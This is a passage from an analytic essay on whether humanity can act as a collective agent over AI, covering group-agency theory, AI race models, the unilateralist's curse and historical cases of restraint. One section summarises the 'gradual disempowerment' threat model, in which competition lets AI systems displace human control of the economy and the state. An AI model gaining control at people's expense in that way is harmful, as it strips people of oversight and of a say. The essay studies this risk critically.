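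Over several generations, Deborah's case becomes typical. Almost nobody alive today would have been born if the industrial revolution had not happened, because different people would have met and had children at different times. Most of us are glad to be alive, but people in almost any other history would be too, if their lives were tolerable. Our gladness is therefore weak evidence that our ancestors took the better course.

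Pettigrew also asks whether a government wrongs people by shaping what they want. On one common view, people are autonomous as long as they endorse their aims on reflection, as the nudged parent does. Pettigrew thinks the better objection is that a government with this power would probably abuse it, for example by putting party propaganda in schools. The risk of abuse is also a reason to discount people's later approval of a change when those who pushed for it have since influenced what people think of it.

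Later approval can still be good evidence. If an islander says the causeway was worth it because her daughter reached the hospital in time, those who opposed it can see her point without sharing her new values. If she says only that she can't imagine living any other way, they learn only that she has adapted. Her approval is also better evidence if she remembers the old life and is free to say she preferred it. Regret may be more informative than approval, since people who regret a change do so despite years of being shaped by it. But those who suffered most may have died before anyone could ask them.

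### When the old standards no longer apply

In all these examples, people can still compare the old life with the new one. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a people who may have lost the means to make that comparison. The Crow of the northern plains lived by hunting buffalo and fighting their neighbours, particularly the Sioux. One of the highest honours for a warrior was to "count coup", for example by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him in any other way. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, the Crow were living on a reservation and the United States had ended wars between tribes.

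Near the end of his life, the Crow chief Plenty Coups told his story to a white writer, but would say little about the years after the buffalo disappeared. "After this nothing happened," he said. He may have meant only that his people were miserable, but Lear thinks he may have meant that nothing could count as an event anymore. For the Crow, an event mattered because of its place in a life of hunting and war. Once that life was impossible, taking an enemy's horses was theft instead of a brave deed, and a man could neither count coup nor fail to, because nothing he did would qualify as an attempt.

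This is a problem for any method that compares scores. A young man on the reservation could say whether he had enough to eat, but he could not give even a low score for how well he was living as a Crow warrior. Much of what had made a life admirable to the Crow no longer applied, though they kept some of their standards. They still cared for their children and could tell an honest person from a liar.

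The Crow didn't choose this transformation, though they had some choice in how to meet it. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream in which the buffalo vanished and a storm knocked down every tree in a forest but one, where the chickadee lived. The elders took it to mean that white people would take over the country, and that the Crow could keep their land if they learned to listen as the chickadee did. The Crow allied with the United States, and they still live on part of that land, although the government took most of it.

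Lear calls the attitude behind this decision "radical hope", meaning hope for something good that the people hoping don't yet have the concepts to describe. He argues that it can be a form of courage and need not be wishful thinking. The idea resembles Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone learning to appreciate wine has reason to continue before she understands what there is to appreciate. But she can learn from people who already appreciate wine, while no one could show the Crow how to live well as a Crow without the buffalo. The Crow could still learn from other people's mistakes, because they had seen what happened to tribes that fought the United States. The chickadee in the dream was wise because it learned this way, by listening to how others had succeeded and failed.

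## Is humanity the kind of thing that can decide and act?

When the Crow allied with the United States, they had chiefs and elders who could speak for the tribe. Nobody can speak for humanity in that way, though people still write that humanity must choose its future with AI. If Toyota's board votes to build a hydrogen engine, Toyota has chosen to build one, but it is much less clear what would have to happen for humanity to have chosen anything.

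### What a group needs

Christian List doubts that any real group has experiences, but he and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that many groups are agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their conditions for agency, which are meant to cover agents of every kind. An agent has beliefs and desires, or something like them. The beliefs represent how things are, the desires move the agent to change how things are, and the agent can process both and act on them. A simple robot that finds fallen bottles and stands them up again would qualify. According to List and Pettit, companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities also qualify.

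Humanity appears to have beliefs and wishes, in a loose way. Scientists almost everywhere agree that burning coal warms the planet, and most people would rather it didn't get much warmer. But no institution works out what humanity should do given that belief and that wish, and then does it. Each government does this for its own country, and the combined result may be one that none of them would have chosen.

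### Three voters and a dangerous technology

A worldwide referendum would not by itself make humanity able to decide and act. List and Pettit's best-known argument shows that counting votes isn't enough even for a group of three.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide whether to restrain a new technology. They agree that they should restrain it if it is dangerous and restraint is feasible, and otherwise not. They vote on each point.

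| | The technology is dangerous | Restraint is feasible | So we should restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but as a group they hold that the technology is dangerous, that restraint is feasible, and that they shouldn't restrain it, which contradicts the rule they all accept. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can also arise in large groups, since each voter could stand for a third of the world.

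In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. When the propositions are connected, as they are here, no procedure can accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give everyone's opinions equal weight, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments for the group. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore give up at least one of the other requirements.

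The group could stop treating every proposition alike. If the three vote only on the first two columns and derive the third, they will restrain the technology, although two of them think they shouldn't. If they vote only on the third column, they will leave it alone, but they will have no shared reason, because Ben thinks restraint is impossible and Chloe thinks it is unnecessary. If an engineer then proves that restraint is feasible, the group can't say whether this should change its decision, because it never took a view on feasibility.

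A group could avoid contradicting itself by taking a position less often. Suppose it accepts a proposition only if more than two-thirds of its members do. To reach the contradiction in the table, more than two-thirds would have to accept each of three claims: that the technology is dangerous, that restraint is feasible, and that they shouldn't restrain it. Fewer than a third would then reject each claim, so at least one person would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But if 70% think the technology is dangerous, 70% think restraint is feasible, and restraint is supported only by the 40% who think both, the group will accept both premises and have no view on what to do, while the people building the technology carry on.

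Another option is to let Ana decide everything, which guarantees consistency but ignores everyone else. Or the group could hope that its members' opinions happen to form a pattern that avoids the problem, for instance because they discussed it beforehand. Discussion often helps, but it can't guarantee the right kind of agreement.

List and Pettit conclude that a group that reasons consistently must sometimes reach judgments that most of its members reject, and that this is why it makes sense to treat the group as an agent in its own right. That may be acceptable in a company, where people who can't live with its decisions can resign, but nobody can resign from humanity. Voting on the premises also gives people a reason to lie. If Ben cares mainly about preventing restraint, he can vote that the technology is safe even though he doesn't believe it. The premise that it is dangerous then loses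 by two votes to one, and the group decides against restraint.

A world referendum would need rules for which questions to ask, in what order, and what to do when the answers conflict. People would have to accept those rules before they knew the results. Humanity has no such rules, so it has not yet reached the point where it would face the discursive dilemma.

### Painting a house and going for a walk

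People can act together without a constitution. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of two people painting a house. On his account, they share an intention to paint it if each intends that they do so, that it come about through both their intentions, and that their more detailed plans fit together. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. Their motives can differ, and one may do it for the money while the other does it because she hates the old colour. But if one insists on painting the whole house red and the other on painting it all blue, and neither will compromise, they don't yet share an intention to paint it together.

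Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out what people owe one another. If two people are out for a walk together and one strides off ahead without a word, the other is entitled to call her back. He wouldn't be if they merely happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. Each has openly shown that they are ready to be committed with the other to walking "as a body", and once both have done so, neither can cancel the commitment alone. She calls people who are jointly committed in this way a "plural subject".

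Neither account requires a board or a voting rule, but Bill Wringe, who has written more than most philosophers on the duties of humanity as a whole, doubts that humanity fits either one better than it fits List and Pettit's. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he finds it implausible that the world's population has the joint readiness to act that Gilbert requires. He adds in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* that the less demanding theories of group agency typically describe small groups whose members can talk face to face, or nearly so.

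Bratman's theory has trouble when people's plans differ in their details. Even if every adult on earth intended that we keep AI under control, one might want Washington to license the most powerful systems, another might want a United Nations agency, and a third might want a ban. Painters who disagree about red or blue paint can talk it over, but billions of people can't. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has argued that plans can interlock in very large groups if people let an authority settle such disagreements, even when many of them care little about the project. That seems right, but a group with an authority has the kind of organisation that Bratman's painters managed without.

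Gilbert thinks that even a whole political society can be jointly committed, although most of its members have never met and know of each other only as, say, the people who live on this island. So for humanity, being strangers is less of an obstacle than the difficulty of saying what would count as showing readiness to commit. Someone who votes, pays her taxes and complains when others don't is arguably showing that she is ready to uphold her country's institutions together with the rest. It is hard to think of anything she does that would show a similar readiness towards everyone alive. And if six billion people did somehow commit themselves, they would bind only each other, so the commitment would still not be humanity's.

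Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, tries to avoid this problem by suggesting that a collective subject may not need an explicit agreement. If it did, he says, human civilisation presumably wouldn't be one, because none of us can choose to stay out. But the walker had a right to complain because his companion had shown she was willing to walk with him. If people can belong to a joint commitment without showing any such willingness, it is hard to see why they should feel bound by it.

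### Can a crowd fail in its duty?

Humanity might have obligations even if it can't decide. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a group can be to blame even though it has no way of deciding. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* discusses her case of passengers who don't know each other and watch someone being abused. None of them could safely stop it alone, but a few of them together obviously could, and nobody acts. We would blame each passenger for not trying to bring the others together. Held thinks we would also blame the passengers as a "random collection" for not acting as a group. When it isn't obvious what to do, she thinks such a collection can still be responsible for not organising itself to decide.

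People need that last claim to argue that humanity is at fault for having no way to govern AI. However, *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (2008) points out that Held and others who reach this conclusion draw it from thought experiments about small groups and then apply it to large-scale failures. A handful of passengers can see each other's faces, know that the others have seen the same thing, and organise when one of them shouts "Come on!" None of this is true of billions of people who disagree about whether anything is wrong.

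Wringe grants for the sake of argument that humanity isn't an agent, but argues that it can still have obligations. He distinguishes the subject of an obligation, who has it, from the addressee, whose behaviour it is supposed to affect. When young children have to be quiet in a theatre, the addressees are their parents, who have to keep the children quiet, not just be quiet themselves. Similarly, Wringe thinks an obligation on all of humanity is addressed to individual people, each of whom has to do something suitably related to it.

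His main example is Germany in 1945. If the German people had a duty to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice, no collective agent could do it, because the state had collapsed, and no individual German could hold anybody legally liable. But individual Germans could have had a duty to help set up a state whose courts could. This also answers the objection that a disorganised group can't organise itself because that would already be a collective act. Two people founding a company aren't yet a company, but their separate actions bring it into existence.

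Another objection is that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do, and a group that isn't a collective agent can't do anything. Wringe replies with the example of a sinking boat. The crew can get the non-swimmers to shore if the swimmers jump out. There is no time for a meeting, and no swimmer can save the boat by jumping alone. If the swimmers all stay put and the non-swimmers drown, the swimmers can hardly excuse themselves by saying that they weren't a collective agent and so couldn't have done anything. Together they could have, in the sense that several people can lift a rock that is too heavy for any one of them.

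Holly Lawford-Smith argues that the soldiers of the German army in 1940 couldn't have launched a coup against Hitler because they had good reason not to trust one another. Wringe answers that they could have stopped him, in his sense of "could", because they would have succeeded if each of them had tried in the right way. He also thinks we might expect them to feel ashamed that they didn't stop him.

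Humanity seems more like the army than the boat. The swimmers can each see what to do, and they don't have to trust anybody because swimming ashore doesn't leave them exposed if the others stay aboard, whereas a soldier who moves first and alone gets shot. Felix Pinkert has proposed that a group can do something together only if there is one salient way of doing it and each member believes she must play her part in it, though he allows the group to get there in several steps. Wringe concedes that humanity probably fails this test for the obligations he has in mind, and so rejects the test. Anne Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, agrees that unstructured groups aren't group agents. Wringe reads her as holding that some of these groups can have duties but humanity can't, because its members can't coordinate well enough.

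Stephanie Collins goes further in her book *Group Duties* (2019), which she summarises in *Precis of Group Duties*. She divides groups by how they are organised. A university is a "collective" because it has a procedure for making decisions. Liberals are a "coalition" because they have no such procedure but know that they share a goal and are disposed to work together for it. Humankind is a mere "combination", since it has neither kind of organisation. Collins argues that anything with a duty must be able to make decisions, because whoever fulfils a duty earns some moral credit, and earning credit requires acting for the right reason, which involves deciding to act. Groups that aren't agents can't make decisions, she argues, so coalitions and combinations have no duties.

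Collins agrees that unorganised groups can do things, but she thinks the long argument over what they can do has been a distraction, because having an ability isn't enough for having a duty. To her, the claim that "humankind must end the fossil fuel industry" is false as stated, but it still implies that individual people have duties to act in response to one another with the aim of ending it. Sometimes this means helping to create an organisation that can do the job, and sometimes people need only adjust to what the others are doing, as the swimmers would.

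A schoolteacher might be convinced that humanity ought to agree on limits for AI. If Held's conclusion extends this far, she shares in a failure to organise, and she is personally to blame if she could have helped to start something and didn't. On Wringe's view, humanity has the obligation, and this gives her a duty to help make it possible to fulfil. *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions* argues that people should do this in particular by supporting suitable institutions. Collins would say that humanity has no obligation, and that the teacher should look at what others are doing and join in where it would help. All three views might lead her to join the same campaign.

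Collins and Wringe differ over cases where everyone has an excuse. If no limits are ever agreed, and each person reasonably expected her own efforts to achieve nothing, Collins's view may imply that nobody failed in a duty even though something terrible happened, whereas on Wringe's view humanity may still have failed in one. In *What Can We Do?* (2025), Wringe argues that people in this position can rightly feel a kind of collective regret, provided they could have formed a suitable agent. He takes this as evidence that groups which aren't agents can have obligations.

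Such regret makes sense, but a person can regret that "we" never got together without thinking that some entity beyond the individual people neglected a duty. Collins's view seems safer for practical purposes, mainly because saying "humanity has failed" can let people avoid asking who could have brought others together.

### Humanity as a teenager

Many writers on the long-term future describe humanity as a single person who is growing up, a comparison the philosopher Toby Ord made popular. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that our power has grown much faster than our wisdom, and that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. Ord makes the comparison most simply in an article from the same year, *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000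 years old, which is like being sixteen in a human life of eighty years. Ord thinks the age fits because adolescents quickly become stronger, are good at getting into trouble, and tend to take short-term benefits without counting long-term costs.

Comparing humanity to a sixteen-year-old illustrates how power can grow faster than judgment, as it does when a teenager gets the keys to a fast car. It also illustrates how much there is to lose. A fatal accident at sixteen takes away most of a life, and if humanity could last another 800,000 years, extinction now would likewise take away most of its lifespan.

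Ord says that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but points out that companies and countries are full of disagreement too, and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. The comparison supports speaking of humanity's interests. An infant has interests before she can make decisions, and we can ask what would be good for humanity whether or not it can decide anything. But the comparison doesn't show that humanity can make choices, because a company's disagreements end in a decision that the company can be held to, and humanity's may never end in one. In a passage of *The Precipice* that Sandberg quotes, Ord goes further and proposes looking at humanity as a "group agent, comprising all of us over all time". Most members of that group are dead or not yet born, so they can have a stake in what happens but can't take part in any decision about it.

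Comparing humanity to a teenager also misrepresents what goes wrong. A teenager who smokes is imprudent because he harms his own later health. When one generation burns coal and a later one lives with the heat, the harm falls on other people. That is unfair, and asking "humanity" for more self-control doesn't describe how to correct it. Even among the living, calling humanity careless spreads the blame evenly over people who did very different things, as Malm and Hornborg objected in the case of climate change.

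Teenagers also tend to grow up whether or not anyone plans it, because their brains keep maturing. The average lifespan of a species doesn't show when a species becomes sensible. Ord does say that humanity has no guardian and will "have to grow up fast", so he isn't complacent, but a reader could still easily take adolescence to be a phase that passes on its own.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applied the comparison to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei believes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which he treats as a test of what our species is like. He writes that whether we pass will depend on our character and determination as a species.

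His own analysis doesn't fit this picture of humanity as a teenager very well. He says humanity is about to be "handed" almost unimaginable power, but the power is coming from a few companies, one of which he runs. He also says stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", because if one company holds back, others will go ahead, and if democratic countries hold back, authoritarian ones won't. (By September he was calling on the industry to pace itself.) A teenager can be undecided about taking a risk, but he doesn't have to worry that part of him will take it first. If rivalry is what makes AI hard to restrain, the outcome could be bad even if every company and government involved had an excellent character. It could also be good without any of them becoming wiser, if they found a way to trust each other.

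When Amodei recommends actions, he mostly stops talking about the species. He asks AI companies to publish data and to steer their customers away from simply cutting staff, governments to tax and regulate, and rich people to give their money away. He hopes that "enough people" will stand on principle. These are sensible people to address, and their actions would be closer to what Collins recommends than to a species passing a test.

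### Which "us"?

Treating humanity as one person is appealing partly because "we" seems to mean the same thing throughout a sentence such as "we could go extinct, so we must decide what to do". In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli finds that people who discuss existential risks (risks of extinction or of losing most of what humanity could become) rarely make clear who "us" refers to.

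One answer is that we are human animals, members of *Homo sapiens*. But then we would go extinct if our descendants slowly evolved into another species, even if they still read our books and spoke some of our languages, and hardly anybody is worried about that. Ord says that his "humanity" would include new kinds of moral agents if we gave rise to them. Another answer is that each of us is essentially a mind. If minds can run on computers as well as brains, some future AI systems might count as some of us. If only they survived, we would not necessarily have died out, though it might still be a catastrophe. Sauchelli doubts that any AI system, at least of the current kind, qualifies, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness.

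One of his footnotes matters more than his main argument for the question of who can decide. In it, he treats "we" as simply the sum of me and each of you, not as a further social object with its own structure. This "we" works for talking about danger, because an asteroid could kill us all just by killing each of us, even if we weren't organised in any way. But a mere sum of people has no means of deciding anything together. In "we could go extinct, so we must decide", the first "we" includes babies, people who have never heard of the danger and perhaps people who don't exist yet. The second "we" can only be people who have some way of deciding, and the sentence doesn't identify them.

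### Getting by without an agent

On any of these accounts, humanity isn't an agent at present. Sandberg, who is more sympathetic to the idea than most, calls its capacity for autonomy "questionable" and blames the "semi-anarchic" system of states. He says institutions allow people to reflect on where the world is going, but don't have enough control over what everyone then does. He still thinks a civilisation may well be a moral agent, because it consists of moral agents who can coordinate on a large scale. But his definition of a civilisation already includes a high degree of coordination, so it doesn't follow that humanity has enough of it.

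Humanity could become an agent. Wringe points out that people could in principle give the whole world a formal decision procedure, for instance through a world state or a worldwide federation, and nothing in the theory of group agency rules this out. Arendt, however, thought that a single power over the whole earth would be a tyranny. A partial step is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, mentioned by Sandberg, under which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It comes close to meeting List and Pettit's conditions. Panels of scientists report regularly on the ozone layer, the parties have an agreed aim, and they can tighten the timetable for everyone by a vote if they fail to reach consensus. Every country in the United Nations has joined, so the world's governments can form a judgment about refrigerants and aerosols and act on it. But the parties are governments,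 and most of the people they represent have never heard of the treaty.

People can also achieve a great deal without becoming one agent. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, which both the United States and the Soviet Union supported during the Cold War. Ten years later, a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch the disease naturally. We can say that humanity eradicated smallpox, although humanity never decided to. The WHO had a plan and did much of the work, governments let its vaccinators in, and hundreds of millions of people agreed to be vaccinated, most of them to protect themselves or their children.

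Eradicating smallpox was possible because hardly anyone stood to gain from keeping it. Each country that got rid of the disease was better off, and no government had to worry that its rivals would get ahead by keeping theirs. A company or country that holds back on AI may well have to worry about that.

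## Can a collective choice hold against competition?

Everyone who builds or governs AI might prefer to go slowly but still rush, because each company and country expects to lose out if it slows down alone. Some scholars think such competition largely decides which technologies spread, whatever people want. If they are right, humanity could make a sincere and nearly unanimous choice about AI and still be unable to keep to it.

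### Does competition choose for us?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and society has to adapt to it. Many scholars of technology reject it because people fund, design and regulate machines, and could do so differently. Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that the view has more merit than its critics allow, and proposed a mechanism for it that he called "military–economic adaptationism". Societies try out technologies for many reasons. A society that finds one that makes it richer or better at war will tend to conquer, outsell or outgrow its rivals, unless they copy it in time. Repeated competition of this kind spreads the technology everywhere, including to places where nobody wanted it.

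Japan shows that a government can restrain a technology while it has few rivals, and that foreign competition can end that restraint. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a large scale. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars, they restricted gun-making to a few workshops, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. Villagers kept plenty of guns for scaring animals off their crops, so Japan never gave them up entirely. The shoguns could restrict gun-making because they had no serious rival at home and few dealings with anyone abroad. In 1853, American warships arrived with guns that Japan couldn't match, and less than twenty years later half the leaders of a new government were touring foreign factories.

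Dafoe stresses that how much choice people have depends on the scale one looks at. Over centuries and continents, competition has time to eliminate those who hold out, while over a few years in one country, people have much more room to choose. Competition also eliminates holdouts only when their rivals are strong enough to be a threat, the technology gives a large advantage, and no authority can restrain everyone at once. Even then, it can explain broad outcomes, such as why every great power has electricity, but not details such as why British plugs have three pins.

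Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders are more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology when states compete more, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by other countries.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like this leave out human agency. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. But people are much less free to refuse a technology when a rival's army is already adopting it. *No True Scotland* offers evidence against determinism from premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways. The essay suggests that more paths were open than people assume, though it also asks whether such cases tell us much about the modern era. Societies that seldom met had less reason to copy one another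 than states do now.

Belief in determinism can also help to make it true. If customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, it fails, and Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could shape what happens in a similar way. A company that is sure its rivals will never slow down has no reason to ask them to. *AI race*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that describing AI development as a winner-takes-all contest may itself hinder cooperation.

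### Too early to know, too late to change

Even without competition, people have to decide at the right time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

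American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Public health experts warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in the streets, but they couldn't prove it, and anyone could hear that the engines ran better. Carmakers designed engines that needed leaded petrol, and refineries invested in producing it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

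Because people can't foresee a technology's effects, Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. Competition makes both harder. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans could keep enough radiologists to take over if the system proved unreliable, but it would have to pay for both, while a competing hospital might pay only for the AI system.

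### A race in which knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how much safety rivals would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

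A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, it doesn't care which team wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill differences matter a lot and cutting corners gains a team relatively little.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and both know that one leads by 0.2. The leader will choose a safety level of only 0.2, because if it took more care, the other team could overtake it by taking less. At 0.2, the other team could only draw level by giving up all precautions, which would gain it nothing because disaster would then be certain. So the leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

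Now suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Taking slightly fewer precautions makes a team slightly more likely to win, but also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

again up to a maximum of 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. There is also a middle case, in which each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

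| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't afford to be careful. It is less surprising that lower enmity reduces the danger, or that more teams increase it here. (When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win.)

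The result is easy to misapply because the information in the model is only about capability. The teams can't make agreements or inspect each other's precautions, and an agreement to slow down would depend on such inspection. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects, and *AI race* points out that a team that concluded it should be secretive might make trust harder to build. Companies that sell their models to the public and advertise the test scores can't go back to not knowing each other's capabilities anyway.

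The teams in the model also know how dangerous their own AI is and accept the risk. A real team may underestimate the danger, and would then take even fewer precautions.

### Ten people who mean well

A collective choice can fail even when no one is competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who want only what is best for everyone but disagree about whether some step would be good. If any of them can take the step alone, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the rest.

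Suppose the step would be harmful, ten people are able to take it, and each has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly judging it beneficial, independently of the others. The probability that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The probability that at least one of them gets it wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

With twenty people, the probability that at least one acts is 0.88. Something similar happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have imported rabbits for hunting and hadn't, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two and thought they could do little harm.

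If the ten people followed a majority vote, the step would go ahead only if at least six of them were wrong, which has a probability of about 1 in 7,000. They could also reduce the risk without talking to each other, by each being more cautious. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, someone acting alone should go ahead if the step looks at all beneficial, but one of four people who could act should do so only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimate. These numbers assume that people make mistakes independently. If all ten have read the same misleading report, they will tend to be wrong together, and voting won't correct the error.

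The same arithmetic works against agreements that need everybody. If a good treaty requires ten signatures, and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing. So a rule that nobody may go ahead until everyone agrees would stop rash governments, but it would also let the most pessimistic or most stubborn government block the others. Bostrom and colleagues cite UN Security Council vetoes as examples, although national interest explains many of them.

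Bostrom and colleagues call their remedy a "principle of conformity", and they admit that history doesn't clearly support it. Many advances began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that deference to authority may once have held people back so strongly that some extra rashness was useful.

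I put more weight on whether anyone can undo the step. A society can tolerate many eccentric inventors if it can abandon their bad ideas, but Australia never got rid of the rabbits Austin released. Publishing all the parameters of an AI model is closer to Austin's case, because other people will have copied them before anyone can take them back.

### When people compete away their own control

In both models, people keep the power to decide but use it badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could also take that power away, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans it.

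Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think a more important reason, though harder to notice, is that firms and states need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and they give workers the money to be customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do these jobs better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose to one that doesn't, and states will face similar pressure from other states. People would still have their votes, but governments would find it much easier to ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, whose governments can be more independent of their citizens.

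An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. Critics reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and that the companies would meanwhile have been using their wealth to influence the state. The critics say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies the long-term future, described the same pressure in a Harvard lecture in October 2026. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own view, not the company's. In it, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human can. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Once this happens throughout the economy, markets may serve the demands of machines at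 least as much as those of people. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect this, and he opposes it.

Jedlička's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that all the feedback in their account makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, protest and change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and uprisings, but they claim that these will lose their force as firms and states come to need people less. English mill workers, for example, could win a strike because the owner couldn't run his machines without them. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while people still have that leverage, and it weakens the longer they wait to use it.

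Institutions may also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it is still one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. Neither case is close to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because these countries' governments still need millions of working people, but both suggest that the institutions a country has beforehand matter.

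Humans could also keep control of AI without governing it collectively, if a few officials and executives held that control and everybody else lost their say. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball's remedies include limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient objects that this would create a monopoly run by the sort of people who are in charge now. That objection is fair, though the Salient's alternative, an AI that helps people become more virtuous, is vague.

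### Three cases of restraint

People have sometimes held back from a useful technology despite competition. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, for fear of creating dangerous bacteria. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

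The scientists who had to agree were a fairly small community, and most relied on public funding. They had other experiments to do in the meantime, and afterwards they could work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Nobody inspected them during the moratorium. They relied on knowing what their colleagues were doing and on scientists having to publish a result to get credit for it. These checks didn't prevent every breach of the official rules that followed. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, and the public learned of the breach months later from the journal *Science*.

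The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer required governments to agree to restrain whole industries permanently. This was easier because relatively few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, was in a good position to sell replacements. Spray cans could already use other gases. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so competition, which might have ruined the agreement, gave countries a reason to join. From 1990, richer members paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

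Members report their own production, but scientists can check the reports by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

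Heritable genome editing means altering an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. There is no worldwide ban on it, but a 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that about 75 countries prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Each country has to agree separately not to allow it, and in effect every clinic with the necessary skills has to agree not to use it. For most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease, doctors can instead test their embryos and implant an unaffected one.

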